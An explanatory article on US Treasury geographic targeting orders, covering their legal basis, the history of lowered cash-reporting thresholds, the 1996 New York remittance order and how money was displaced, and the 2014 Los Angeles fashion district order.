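# Geographic targeting orders and temporarily lowered reporting thresholds

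## Cash reports and the power to change them for one place and time

A geographic targeting order is a temporary US Treasury order that requires certain kinds of business in a specific area to report, or keep records of, transactions that the ordinary rules do not cover. An order lasts at most 180 days, but the Treasury can renew it. Some orders have lowered the threshold for reporting cash payments from $10,000 to $3,000, and one lowered it to $200. Others have required title insurers to name the people behind companies that buy homes, or banks to submit their records of transfers abroad. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, issues the orders and receives the reports.

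The orders are a working example of a reporting threshold that officials can raise or lower for one place. Anyone designing a requirement to report very large uses of computing power, such as those that train AI models, faces a similar choice between a fixed threshold and an adjustable one.

### The ordinary duties

A geographic targeting order adds to the reports that US businesses already file. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require records and reports that are useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes the main duties in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). A financial institution files a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Financial institutions include money services businesses, which are non-bank firms that send money, cash checks,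 exchange currency or sell money orders. An ordinary trade or business instead files Form 8300 when it receives more than $10,000 in cash in one payment or several related ones. The amount alone triggers either report, so a filing doesn't mean the customer is suspected of wrongdoing.

A suspicious activity report depends on judgment. Certain financial institutions must file one when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves money laundering, tax evasion or another crime, or that the customer designed it to evade the Act. The duty does not apply below a minimum amount, which is $5,000 for banks. Traders without this duty may voluntarily use Form 8300 to report a suspicious payment of any size.

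Anyone who moves more than $10,000 in cash across the border must also report it on FinCEN Form 105, unless an exemption applies. Banks and money transmitters must keep records of funds transfers of $3,000 or more. These records stay with the business, and investigators see them only if they ask.

### Structuring

Money launderers can avoid a fixed, public reporting threshold by keeping each transaction from exceeding it. Depositing $30,000 in drug cash at once triggers a report, but depositing $10,000 on each of three days does not, because only amounts above $10,000 must be reported. Splitting transactions to avoid reports in this way is called structuring. The Code of Federal Regulations bans structuring, attempting it, and helping someone else do it. The ban is hard to apply because a $9,000 deposit from a drug courier looks the same as one from a busy restaurant. Sometimes the business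 handling the money takes part in the scheme. The New York firm Vigo Remittance Corp. pleaded guilty to structuring in July 1996, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Acts Against Flow of Dirty Money to Colombia*.

Lowering the threshold makes splitting more laborious. To stay below a $1,000 trigger, the same $30,000 needs about 30 transactions, and below a $200 trigger about 150, each with a fee, a trip to the counter and a chance that a clerk will remember the customer. But a lower threshold also catches wages, rent and money sent home to relatives, so a permanent national cut would produce a large volume of reports on people of no interest to investigators. A cut that covers one district for a few months could bring some of the benefit with far fewer reports. Congress gave the Treasury the power to make such a cut because of structuring. The Treasury said in its first rule on the subject that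 Congress was worried about schemes to keep cash transactions below $10,000 in certain parts of the country. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal regulator of savings banks, reprinted that rule in *Geographic Reporting Of Certain Domestic Currency Transactions* (1989).

### What the law allows, clause by clause

The power comes from section 5326 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Records of certain domestic transactions*. A Treasury regulation, 31 CFR 1010.370, *Reports of certain domestic transactions*, repeats it and adds procedure.

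The Secretary of the Treasury must find that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that extra records or reports are necessary, either to carry out the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act or to prevent evasion of it. This test is undemanding, since the statute does not require a hearing or evidence against any particular business. The Secretary, who has delegated the power to the director of FinCEN, may act with or without a request from a federal or state law enforcement official. FinCEN officials told GAO that law enforcement agencies had requested every order from 1996 until 2016, when FinCEN issued the real-estate order on its own initiative.

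An order may bind any domestic financial institution, any other trade or business, or any group of either, "in a geographic area". The regulation defines this as any area in one or more states, territories or their political subdivisions, and sets no maximum size. In 1989 the Treasury expected its first orders to cover anything from a few city blocks to a large metropolitan area. Recent orders have covered dozens of counties, as Him Das, Sam Kleiner and Roberto Gonzalez, who advise banks on these rules, write in *How Geographic Targeting Orders have taken center in the US AML toolkit* (2026). Courts are now considering whether so broad a measure is still an order or is a general rule that needs notice and comment.

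The section covers any payment, receipt or transfer of funds at or above an amount that the Secretary sets. It sets no minimum for that amount. Several of the 33 commenters on the 1989 draft rule asked for one, but the Treasury refused, saying it had to be able to respond to changing law enforcement needs.

An order can require the business to obtain information about the transaction and anyone else who takes part in it, keep a record, and file a report. It can also require a record without a report. Unlike the statute, the regulation's wording also lets an order demand a report from "any other person participating in the type of transaction". FinCEN treats its authority as exactly as broad as the statute, so it is unclear how much those words add.

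Under a separate subsection, the Treasury may require a bank to ask a business that deposits money for a copy of any report the business filed when it received that money. If the business does not provide one, the bank notifies the Treasury.

Under the regulation, the Secretary must specify in the order the dollar amount and types of transaction to be reported, the form to use, where to send it, the start and end dates, a Treasury contact and how long the business must keep its records. The order goes to the business's chief executive, and any revision must be in writing. Banks ordinarily exempt some regular cash customers from currency transaction reports. Unless the order provides otherwise, a bank may keep using exemptions it has already granted but may not grant new ones.

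A business under an order may not disclose the order's existence or terms to anyone, except as the Secretary prescribes. Orders are therefore secret by default, unless the Treasury chooses to make them public. The reasoning goes back to 1989, when the Treasury feared that criminals who learned which bank branch had the lower threshold would use another. If a customer asked about the form, bank staff were to say only that a federal regulation required it. Such secrecy is feasible for one branch but much less so for an order with thousands of recipients, and the Treasury has announced its large orders openly.

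Section 5326 sets no penalties of its own, so the general penalties of the Bank Secrecy Act apply. In 1989 a wilful violation carried a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. According to LexBlog, the border order of 2025 has the same criminal maximums. Civil penalties are also possible. Under FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order* for currency carriers (2014), a failure to report could also lead to seizure and forfeiture of the cash.

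**Duration and renewal.** No order may run for more than 180 days unless the Treasury renews it, which requires a new finding of reasonable grounds. Commenters in 1989 wanted a limit on the number of renewals. The Treasury declined to set one, though it acknowledged that Congress had asked for orders of "limited duration". Nothing else in the text prevents indefinite renewal. FinCEN renewed the real-estate orders for nearly ten years, and Das and colleagues describe them as permanent in practice.

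### From 60 days to 180

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988 created a narrower version of the power. It applied only to financial institutions, covered transactions in coin, currency or other monetary instruments, and could be used for at most 60 days at a time. FinCEN's *Orders Imposing Additional Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021) traces the three amendments that followed.

In 1992 the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act made secrecy a legal duty; the Treasury had previously only requested it. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 raised the maximum period from 60 days to 180 and extended the power to businesses outside finance. In 2017 the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act replaced the references to coin and currency with "funds", which made clear that an order could cover a bank transfer. It also allowed the Secretary to issue an order after finding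 that extra reporting was necessary either to carry out the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act or to prevent evasion, where both findings had previously been required.

The regulation still gave the limit as 60 days until November 2021, twenty years after Congress had changed it. FinCEN issued longer orders in the meantime. Its order for the Los Angeles fashion district, for example, took effect on 9 October 2014 for 180 days (FinCEN 2014). FinCEN says that section 5326 is self-executing, meaning that the Treasury can use it without any regulation, so the outdated limit never restricted the Treasury's orders. FinCEN corrected the regulation without inviting comments because the change only copied the statute.

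### The settings of an order

For each order, FinCEN separately chooses the area, the type of business, the type of transaction, the amount, the data required and the duration.

The area may be as small as five Miami-Dade ZIP codes, as in the order for electronics exporters described in Holland & Knight's law firm note, *FinCEN's New Geographic Targeting Order Focuses on Miami-Based Businesses* (2015). It may also be a stretch of border. In FinCEN's *Texas GTO*, the order for currency carriers covered the land border from the Del Rio crossing down to Brownsville. The type of business can be a legal category, such as "bank", or a much looser description. The Los Angeles order applied to flower shops, lingerie stores, and any store with "import" or "export" in its name.

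Orders are limited largely by the type of transaction they cover. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order* for South Florida check cashers (2015) applied only when a customer cashed a federal tax refund check for more than $1,000, so almost all of their business was unaffected. An order can also set an upper limit on the amount. The latest order for the southwest border, in force from September 2026, covers cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). Transactions above $10,000 require the ordinary currency transaction report.

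The information an order requires can matter as much as the dollar amount that triggers a report. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), FinCEN estimated that each transaction under an order would take a business 25 minutes, 20 for the report and 5 for the record. FinCEN assumed that the business already has the information from its normal work, such as the amount and the name, address and date of birth of a party. That is plausible for a bank's own customer. It is less plausible for the South Florida order, under which a check casher had to take a digital photograph of the customer and a thumbprint on the check, or for the Minnesota order of 2026, which calls for the birth date of a payee abroad whom the bank has never met.

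Most orders since 2014 have run for all or nearly all of the period allowed. The Miami order ran from 28 April to 25 October 2015, according to the law firm note *FinCEN Releases A Geographic Targeting Order Concerning Currency Reporting Laws* by Greenberg Traurig (2015). FinCEN then renewed it for another 180 days (FinCEN, 2015).

### Lowering a threshold, creating a duty, converting a record

People often speak of these orders as "lowered thresholds". Only some of them are, and an order can do three quite different things.

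A geographic targeting order can lower an existing threshold. A business that already reports cash transactions above $10,000 must temporarily report smaller ones too. *FinCEN cracking down on money laundering*, from the accounting firm 415 Group, reports that the threshold for the Miami exporters fell from $10,000 to $3,000. The border order of March 2025 lowered the threshold for currency transaction reports to $200 for money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes, which ePayResources' *FinCEN GTO Affects Texas MSBs* lists. Staff already know the form but fill it in more often. In 1989, the Treasury described the practical effect of the new power as permission to lower the currency reporting threshold.

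An order can also create a duty where none existed. The real-estate orders required title insurers to tell the government who owned a company that bought a house. The South Florida check cashers had to keep new records but not file new reports. The orders for currency carriers in California and Texas also created a duty, but they left the $10,000 threshold unchanged. Armored car firms had been exempt from the border report. FinCEN suspended that exemption at two California crossings because, it said, US and Mexican authorities suspected misuse. In August 2015 it issued a similar order for eight crossings in Texas, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Renews Southern California Geographic Targeting Order* (2015).

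Finally, an order can turn records already kept into reports. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements on Certain Financial Institutions* (2026), the renewed Minnesota order, defines its covered transactions by reference to the $3,000 record-keeping rule. Banks already had to keep a record when a customer sent $3,000 or more abroad. If the customer's address is in Hennepin or Ramsey County, the order also requires the bank to send that record to FinCEN in a spreadsheet file by the end of the following month. The order also creates a new duty to the extent that it asks for information the old records do not contain, such as whether the money came from a government contract or benefit program.

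The Miami and Minnesota orders both use a $3,000 threshold, but to different effect. The Miami order lowered the threshold for cash reports by 70 percent, so the reports began to cover an exporter's customer who had kept payments at $9,000. The Minnesota order left the existing threshold in place and changed who receives the information.

### Public orders from 1996 to 2026

FinCEN officials told GAO of at least eight orders issued before the real-estate program began in 2016. The dates of the first Minnesota order come from *FinCEN Issues Initiatives to Combat Fraud in Minnesota* (2026), by the payments association UMACHA. Most of the rest come from FinCEN releases, including *Treasury Anti-Money Laundering Regulations* (1997) for the first New York order and *Treasury Cracks Down on Remittances to Dominican Republic* for the two that followed it. Renewals share a row with the original order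 unless FinCEN changed the settings.

| Period | Area | Business | Transaction and amount | Data required | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 August 1996; 60 days, renewed | New York metropolitan area | Licensed money transmitters and their agents | Cash remittances to Colombia, $750 or more | Sender and recipient | FinCEN |
| From 2 September 1997; 60 days | New York metropolitan area | 15 money remitters and their agents | Cash remittances to the Dominican Republic, $750 or more | Details of the remittance | FinCEN |
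| From 2 September 1997; 60 days | Puerto Rico | Five money remitters and their agents | Cash remittances to the Dominican Republic, $750 or more | Details of the remittance | FinCEN |
| 11 August 2014 to 7 February 2015; later renewed | San Ysidro and Otay Mesa crossings, California | Armored cars and other currency carriers | Cash carried across the border, more than $10,000 | All parties to the shipment | FinCEN |
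| From 9 October 2014; 180 days | Los Angeles fashion district | Garment, perfume, electronics, travel and other named trades | Cash received, $3,000 | Details of the cash payment | FinCEN |
| 28 April to 25 October 2015; renewed | Five ZIP codes in Miami-Dade County, Florida | About 700 businesses, mainly electronics exporters | Cash received, $3,000 | Details of the cash payment | 415 Group; Greenberg Traurig |
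| 3 August 2015 to 30 January 2016 | Miami-Dade and Broward Counties, Florida | Check cashers | Federal tax refund checks, more than $1,000 | Identity document, photograph, phone number, thumbprint (record only) | FinCEN |
| Issued August 2015 | Eight border crossings in Texas | Armored cars and other currency carriers | Cash carried across the border, more than $10,000 | All parties to the shipment | Orrick |
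| Issued January 2016; renewed until February 2026 | Manhattan and Miami-Dade County; later fourteen jurisdictions | Title insurers | Home purchases by legal entities without a loan, above a set price | Beneficial owners with 25% or more | GAO; Das and colleagues |
| April to September 2025 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas | Money services businesses | Cash transactions, $200 | Currency transaction report | ePayResources |
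| 10 September 2025 to 6 March 2026 | Parts of Arizona, California and Texas | Money services businesses | Cash transactions, $1,000 to $10,000 | Currency transaction report, verified identity | FinCEN |
| 12 February to 10 August 2026; renewed to 6 February 2027 | Hennepin and Ramsey Counties, Minnesota | Banks and money transmitters | Transfers abroad, $3,000 or more | Payer, payee, any government source of the money | UMACHA; FinCEN |
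| 7 March to 2 September 2026 | Parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas | Money services businesses | Cash transactions, $1,000 to $10,000 | Currency transaction report, verified identity | FinCEN |
| 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | ZIP codes in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico | Money services businesses | Cash transactions, $1,000 to $10,000 | Currency transaction report, verified identity | Orrick |

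This list may be incomplete, because FinCEN can forbid businesses to reveal that an order exists, and nobody outside the government can count the secret orders. Das and colleagues expect that court rulings against broad public orders could push FinCEN toward narrower, confidential ones.

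## Lowering the amount: the 1996 New York remittance order and where the money went

In August 1996 the Treasury required a group of New York money transmitters to report cash transfers to Colombia of $750 or more. It had issued geographic targeting orders only twice before, in Phoenix in 1989 and Houston in 1991. Most of the evidence on what followed comes from two documents. *Use by the Department of the Treasury of the Geographic Targeting Order* (1997) is the record of a hearing on 11 March 1997 before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services. FinCEN's *Proposed Amendments to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1997) is a May 1997 notice that proposed making the lower threshold national.

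Both documents come from people with a stake in the order, and no critic of it testified at the hearing. The witnesses included Raymond Kelly, the Treasury under secretary who issued the order; Robert Litt of the Department of Justice, whose prosecutors had asked for it; and Martin O'Boyle of the New York police, whose officers helped enforce it.

### How the money left New York

A money transmitter takes cash at a counter and pays out the same value somewhere else. Nearly all licensed New York firms worked through agents, often small shops that also sold travel or pagers. The agent took the cash, recorded the sender's and recipient's names, and deposited the money in a bank account the transmitter controlled. The transmitter wired the day's total abroad, where a partner firm paid the recipients.

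Each licensed firm chose its own agents, with almost no outside oversight. O'Boyle told the House committee that New York had 42 licensed firms with 12,500 agents in 1994 and 52 firms with 15,000 agents a year later, although neither immigration nor incomes had grown enough to explain the increase. Kelly understood that the state had three inspectors for the whole industry.

The El Dorado Task Force, a group of about 140 federal, state and local investigators, had been studying these firms since 1992. Drug traffickers brought large amounts of cash to corrupt agents, who invented senders and recipients for it. An agent could enter a $30,000 delivery in the books as eleven unrelated remittances, each below the $3,000 at which a transmitter had to keep a record. This was structuring, done by the business instead of the customer. According to FinCEN, the task force's work had led to 97 convictions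 and the forfeiture of more than $10 million by May 1997. But prosecuting agents one at a time had limited effect because the licensed firms let them reopen at new addresses, which was the argument for an order covering many firms at once.

### The household arithmetic

To justify the order, investigators compared the money going to Colombia with the incomes of the people who might be sending it. They picked twelve transmitters that each did more than 10 percent of its business with Colombia. Together they sent about $1.2 billion a year to South America, including about $800 million to Colombia. Census data showed 25,521 Colombian households in New York City, with a median income of about $27,000.

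Dividing $800 million by 25,521 gives about $31,300 a year for each household, which is more than the median household earned. Kelly and the subcommittee's chairman both put the figure at $50,000. Two months later, FinCEN gave about $30,000, which is correct for $800 million. The $50,000 figure probably came from dividing the wrong total. The twelve firms' transfers to all of South America come to about $47,000 a household, and a $1.3 billion total that O'Boyle cited, which also included other destinations, comes to about $51,000.

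The conclusion is still correct despite the mistake. Multiplying 25,521 households by $27,000 gives $689 million, so even if every household had sent its entire pre-tax income, the total would have fallen $111 million short.

The estimate has several weaknesses. A median multiplied by the number of households usually understates total income, because a few high earners raise the average. A census misses people, especially those without immigration papers. The household count covered the city, but the transmitters also had customers in the suburbs and New Jersey, and some senders were surely not Colombian. Still, these errors would have to be very large to explain the gap. Kelly put genuine family remittances at roughly $80 million a year, or about $3,100 a household. At that rate, it would take about 255,000 households to send $800 million, ten times the number in the census.

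The calculation is good evidence that most of the money did not come from ordinary families. It can't show that the money came from drugs, since undeclared business income or payments for imports would produce the same gap, and it doesn't implicate any particular transmitter, agent or customer. The link to drugs came from search warrants, undercover work and financial records. Together with that evidence, the calculation easily met the statute's test of reasonable grounds. Kelly told the House committee that the two earlier orders had faced court challenges and this one had not, which he attributed to its factual basis.

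### Terms, coverage and renewals

The Treasury chose $750 because investigators estimated that a typical legitimate remittance to Colombia was between $200 and $500. The order applied when the customer paid in cash or in monetary instruments such as money orders made out to the bearer. Before the order, Kelly said, a customer could send up to $3,000 anonymously. The order required anyone sending $750 or more to show photo identification.

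Agents reported covered transfers daily on a special form, and the licensed transmitters separately sent the same information electronically each week. Investigators could compare the two sets of reports to find transfers that an agent had left out or altered. The order also required reports of any transaction or pattern that looked suspicious.

The order began on 7 August 1996 with the twelve transmitters and their 1,600 agents. The Treasury extended it to 22 transmitters and about 3,500 agents in October, according to FinCEN's fact sheet of May 1997, and added one more transmitter in April 1997. Under the 60-day limit then in force, the Treasury had renewed it six times by September 1997, and the Colombia orders expired later that year, according to Passut's article *FinCEN's Latest GTO Will Rechannel Illicit Funds Through New ZIP Codes* (2025). Kelly estimated that running the order took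 the equivalent of 30 full-time staff.

On 2 September 1997 the Treasury applied the same $750 threshold to transfers to the Dominican Republic. One order covered 15 New York firms with about 3,400 agents, and another covered five firms in Puerto Rico. The New York firms sent more than $500 million a year to the country. In its announcement FinCEN argued that the city's Dominican population could not account for the volume, but it did not give the number of households or their incomes, so readers cannot check the calculation as they can for Colombia. Kelly expected these orders to lead to prosecutions and to supply information for a permanent rule.

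### What happened to the transfers

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said in *Remarks of Secretary Rubin* that the flow of drug money through the targeted firms had "virtually dried up" after the order. O'Boyle testified that the flow of dollars to Colombia through these firms had stopped almost overnight.

Official figures show that total transfers to Colombia by the covered transmitters fell by about 30 percent, which Kelly called a conservative figure. A 30 percent cut from $800 million a year leaves $560 million, still seven times Kelly's estimate of what families were sending. Litt said transfers fell by 70 to 80 percent at the firms that had depended most on Colombia.

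Separating large transfers from small ones resolves much of the disagreement. At three major licensed firms, transfers above $750 fell 96.8 percent, from $67.5 million to $2.1 million, though O'Boyle did not say which periods he was comparing. Meanwhile, the total sent to Colombia in transfers below $750 appears to have almost doubled, according to FinCEN.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much money stayed with the transmitters in smaller pieces. Suppose that large transfers fell by 96.8 percent at every covered firm, that small ones exactly doubled, and that the total fell by 30 percent. Then, if *s* is the share of the money that customers originally sent in small transfers,

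2*s* + 0.032(1 − *s*) = 0.70

and *s* comes to about 0.34. On a base of $800 million, large transfers would have fallen from about $530 million a year to $17 million, while small ones rose from about $270 million to $540 million. More than half of the money that left the reportable range would have reappeared just beneath it. The three firms may not have been typical, so the exact share is uncertain, but a 30 percent fall in the total and a near-doubling of small transfers can only fit together if a lot of money moved below the line.

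The lower threshold therefore produced few reports. Because each reported transfer was at least $750, the three firms' remaining $2.1 million came from at most about 2,900 transfers. Litt took the small number of reports as a sign that the order was not burdening legitimate customers. That is plausible, given what families usually sent, but successful structuring would also produce few reports.

Investigators also used the missing reports. They looked for agents whose business had shifted to small transfers and searched 22 of them. By May 1997, all but five of those businesses had closed, prosecutors had indicted five people, and four people had pleaded guilty. The first to plead guilty was the owner of two agencies, who admitted in January that she had failed to file reports under the order. Hers was the first criminal case prosecutors had brought in connection with a geographic targeting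 order.

Texas investigators had used similar evidence in Houston in the early 1990s. State law required a customer's identification for any wire transfer over $1,000. When an agent split transfers to stay below that amount, investigators watched the shop and compared the number of people who walked in with the number of customers in its books. A launderer who evades a lower threshold has to invent many more customers, and each false entry is possible evidence.

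Several transmitters stopped sending money to Colombia, and one surrendered its license just before the order took effect. The fee for a transfer to Colombia fell from 7 percent to 5 percent, which benefited families sending money home. The drop is consistent with the loss of customers who had been willing to pay more, but it doesn't show where those customers went.

### Five ways to move

Displacement can take five forms: people can change the amount, place, channel, legal form or timing of each transaction. The New York record contains evidence on all five, though the quality of that evidence varies a great deal.

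The evidence is strongest for a change of amount, where someone keeps using the same business but makes each transaction smaller. Transfers below $750 nearly doubled at the transmitters themselves, and the searches and guilty pleas also point to smaller transactions.

Customers could avoid the order by carrying out the same transaction where it did not apply. Kelly told the House committee that most of the missing money had left the New York area, either through transmitters in other East Coast cities or as smuggled cash. At the same hearing, Litt said transfers to Colombia had dropped significantly "both in the GTO area and elsewhere". Neither official gave figures for other cities, so the amount that moved to transmitters there is unknown. FinCEN also had some grounds to think that customers were sending money to Colombia through other Latin American countries. Such a transfer could go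 unreported under the order if the agent didn't know the final destination.

The money does not seem to have moved to New York transmitters outside the order, because their business with Colombia also fell. FinCEN took this as a sign that a few senior money brokers controlled much of the flow. Kelly said the cartel had told its people almost overnight to stop using the transmitters. If so, a single instruction could end the cartel's use of New York transmitters, including those the order did not cover.

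The money that changed channels moved mainly as bulk cash, which couriers carried or shippers hid in freight. At the Port of Miami, customs agents found $6.2 million in banknotes inside electronic goods that smugglers had emptied. O'Boyle also reported more use of money orders, traveler's checks and "smurf" accounts (bank accounts that take many small deposits on behalf of traffickers), but he gave no amounts for these.

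People can also avoid a reporting duty by changing the legal form of a transaction to one the duty does not cover, as in New York's peso trade. A trafficker has dollars in New York and needs pesos in Colombia, while a Colombian importer has pesos and needs dollars to pay an American supplier. The importer gives the trafficker pesos in Colombia and gets the dollars in New York for less than the official exchange rate. The importer uses the dollars to buy goods, which are shipped to Colombia. No one has sent a remittance, and the American supplier sees only a customer paying a bill. The importer also avoids Colombian taxes on the exchange. The trade existed before the order, and O'Boyle said it had grown steadily since, but he did not say how much of the growth came from the order.

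Finally, a launderer can change when the money moves, by hurrying it out before an order starts, holding it while the order lasts, or going back to the old method when it ends. Kelly said that the cartel's cash piled up after the order began, which suggests at least a short delay. FinCEN expected launderers to return to New York transmitters once the order expired, and cited this as a reason for a permanent rule. The Treasury's published figures date from when the order was still in force, so they cannot confirm that prediction.

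### Was the money exposed, or did it merely move?

The Treasury did not deny that money had moved, but argued that the displacement had helped investigators, because a container full of banknotes is bulky, slow to move, and easier to find and confiscate than a wire transfer hidden among thousands of others. Prosecutors and police had planned for this before the order took effect, arranging extra surveillance, searches at airports and the border, and watches on known smuggling routes. Officials then pointed to the rise in seized cash as proof that the plan had worked.

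The sources differ on how large the rise was.

| Reported result | Period | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50 million, about four times more | First six months | Prior years | FinCEN fact sheet, May 1997 |
| Over $50 million, over three times higher | First seven months | Comparable periods in prior years | FinCEN notice, May 1997 |
| 400 percent increase | Not given | Not given | FinCEN release on the Dominican orders |
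| Kennedy Airport: nine times higher | First half of the order's period | Same period in 1995 | FinCEN release on the Colombia order |
| Kennedy Airport up 40 percent, Newark up 240 percent, Miami up 606 percent | From August 1996 to the March 1997 hearing | Not given | House committee |

The first three rows probably describe the same seizures. Four times as much is an increase of 300 percent, not 400, so the later figure looks like a careless restatement of the earlier one. The two figures for Kennedy Airport are much further apart. They may cover different periods, or one may count dollars and the other the number of seizures. Such totals also depend on a few large finds. Kelly showed the subcommittee news footage reporting that about $15 million had been seized in Miami in a single week, nearly a third of the national total for six months.

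Still, the amounts were large enough to matter to traffickers. A 30 percent fall from $800 million a year is about $120 million over six months. If seizures were normally a quarter of the $50 million seized, the extra cash seized was about $37 million, or 31 percent of the money that no longer went through the transmitters. Losing nearly a third of that cash would be far worse for traffickers than paying a 7 percent fee, so on this estimate the official reading would be right.

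The estimate holds only if the order displaced all the extra cash, and there is good reason to doubt that it did. O'Boyle could say only that $17.3 million of the cash seized in Miami was known to have come from New York City. The subcommittee's chairman recalled customs officials telling him that they examined about one shipment in a hundred. With good intelligence, searches can find much more than 1 percent of smuggled cash, but intercepting 31 percent of a new stream would still be remarkable. Either more money left the transmitters than the 30 percent fall indicates, or the extra searches also caught cash that would have been smuggled without the order.

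Seizures alone cannot settle the question because they depend on two unknowns:

cash seized = cash smuggled × share intercepted

A rise in seizures could mean that smugglers moved more cash, that customs agents caught a larger share of it, or both. Seizures would quadruple, for example, if smuggling quadrupled and agents caught the same share, or if smuggling stayed level and they caught four times the share. The New York order was meant to increase the amount of cash smuggled, and the planned searches were meant to increase the share caught at the same time. If the trade merely moved to smuggled cash, agents would seize more of it even though most of the money still reached Colombia.

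The total amount of money reaching traffickers by every route, or the price they paid to launder it, would be better evidence, but officials had neither figure. They also had no comparable city that received only the order or only the extra searches. Kelly told Representative Carolyn Kilpatrick that it was difficult to say how far the order had reduced the drug trade.

The figures support the narrower claim that the order largely closed one cheap and convenient route for large transfers, led to the closure of some corrupt agents, and forced some traffickers to use methods with a higher risk of loss. It is unknown whether less drug money left the country.

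### The permanent $750 rule

The Treasury used its evidence of displacement to argue for a national rule. On 21 May 1997 FinCEN proposed requiring money transmitters nationwide to report cash transfers abroad of $750 to $10,000. It wrote that targeting orders were "intended to illuminate, rather than solve, long-term enforcement problems". A national rule would keep launderers from avoiding the requirement by using another city, as they could under an order limited to New York.

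FinCEN extended the proposal to every foreign destination because, it argued, a rule for one country would lead senders to route the money through a third country first. It left banks out because they already had regular examinations and had to report suspicious transactions, but it asked for comments on whether to include them.

The rule would have given transmitters 30 days to file each report and required them to check the sender's photo identification. FinCEN expected 300,000 reports a year. It estimated that businesses would spend $2.4 million completing the forms and $1 million keeping records, but admitted that such estimates were "extremely hard to generate". The average transfer abroad was about $320, so FinCEN thought most customers would not notice the rule. At the March hearing, Representative Nydia Velázquez, whose district included many of the Queens agents, had asked how the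 government would avoid unfairly targeting poor immigrants who used transmitters as their bank. Kelly replied that officials had to be sensitive to the problem, while Litt and O'Boyle pointed to the level of the threshold.

FinCEN published two other proposals on the same day. One would require money services businesses to register with the Treasury, and the other would require money transmitters and sellers of money orders and traveler's checks to report suspicious transactions. The Treasury adopted the registration rule in August 1999 and the reporting rule in March 2000 (Federal Register, 2000). Reporting was to begin in January 2002.

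FinCEN's *Fact Sheet on MSB Registration Rule*, which accompanied the 1999 rule, said that action on the $750 proposal was "being deferred" but that the Treasury was not withdrawing it at that time. The Treasury never put the threshold into force, so FinCEN needed new orders to lower the amount along the Mexican border in 2025 and 2026.

The fact sheet gives no reason for the delay. FinCEN had said the $750 rule might not be permanent, and had described it partly as a stopgap to supply information until registration and suspicious transaction reporting took effect. The case for a stopgap was weaker once the Treasury adopted the other two rules. But suspicious transaction reporting did not start until more than four years after the proposal, and in the meantime nothing replaced the information the $750 reports would have provided.

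Other attempts at a permanent cut have failed. In 1986 the Treasury proposed reports on cash purchases of bank checks, money orders and traveler's checks of $3,000 or more. It received about 300 comments, mostly against the lower amount, and withdrew the plan in 1988. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the threshold for keeping records of international transfers from $3,000 to $250. The American Bankers Association asked them to drop the proposal (*ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers*, ABA Banking Journal, 2020), and the agencies later withdrew it, according to the journal.

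## Reaching ordinary shops: the 2014 Los Angeles fashion district order

The New York order applied to firms whose whole business was moving money, but not to the American suppliers in the peso trade, who took traffickers' cash as payment for goods. In October 2014 FinCEN put a reporting duty on about 2,300 businesses of this kind in downtown Los Angeles, most of them shops selling items like jeans, fabric, perfume and phones. Small shops like these rarely have compliance staff, so the order tested whether a lowered threshold works when shopkeepers have to apply it.

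### How jeans turn dollars into pesos

In 2010 Mexico limited most bank customers to $7,000 a month in dollar cash deposits, which made it harder for traffickers to bank their dollars there, according to Apparel News' *L.A. Textiles Executives Sentenced to Prison for Laundering Mexican Cartel Drug Money*. Traffickers then relied more on the black market peso exchange, a method already in use in New York in the 1990s. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles described its steps in *Large-Scale Law Enforcement Effort Targets Downtown Los Angeles Businesses*.

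Suppose a trafficker has $100,000 in cash in Los Angeles, and a shop owner in Mexico wants $100,000 worth of jeans, or 8,000 pairs at $12.50 each. The price is realistic. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. tightens scrutiny of fashion district for money laundering* (2014), a wholesaler said that $3,000 bought 200 to 300 pairs, which is $10 to $15 a pair. The exchange rate and discounts in this example are illustrative. At 13 pesos to the dollar, the cash is worth 1.3 million pesos.

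1. A peso broker agrees to buy the dollars from the trafficker for 1,105,000 pesos, 15 percent below the official rate, and to sell them to the shop owner for 1,235,000 pesos, 5 percent below it.
2. A courier takes the cash to the wholesaler in Los Angeles, who marks the shop owner's bill as paid.
3. The wholesaler exports the jeans to Mexico.
4. The shop owner sells them for pesos and pays the broker 1,235,000.
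5. The broker keeps 130,000 pesos and gives the trafficker the other 1,105,000.

Laundering the money has cost the trafficker 195,000 pesos, of which the broker earns 130,000 and the shop owner saves 65,000. The jeans and the bill are genuine, so a customs officer sees an ordinary export. The wholesaler is the only legitimate business that could notice that the cash came from someone other than the buyer. A report from the wholesaler could expose the scheme, but a wholesaler who is part of it has a strong incentive not to file one.

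### The September raids

On 10 September 2014 about 1,000 officers searched businesses and homes in and around the fashion district and arrested nine people. According to Apparel News' *2014 Newsmakers*, the investigation had begun in May 2013, when informants identified brokers who were sending cash to the shops, and undercover agents began posing as couriers.

Published totals for the seizures range from $65 million to $140 million because they cover different assets and dates. On the day of the raids, prosecutors estimated at least $65 million in cash and bank accounts. Within weeks, officials had counted more than $90 million in cash alone. Press reports that combined cash with other assets, such as Apparel News' *Feds Want to See increased Scrutiny of Cash Transactions*, gave a figure of $100 million. In October, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Geographic Targeting Order Issued By FinCEN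 Aims At Money Laundering* listed about $45 million in property and bank accounts in addition to the $90 million in cash. Apparel News' *Investigators Raise Tally to $140 Million in Fashion District Cartel Money-Laundering Scheme* put the total at nearly $140 million by the following spring, with $90 million in cash, $37.5 million in bank accounts, and the rest in property and merchandise.
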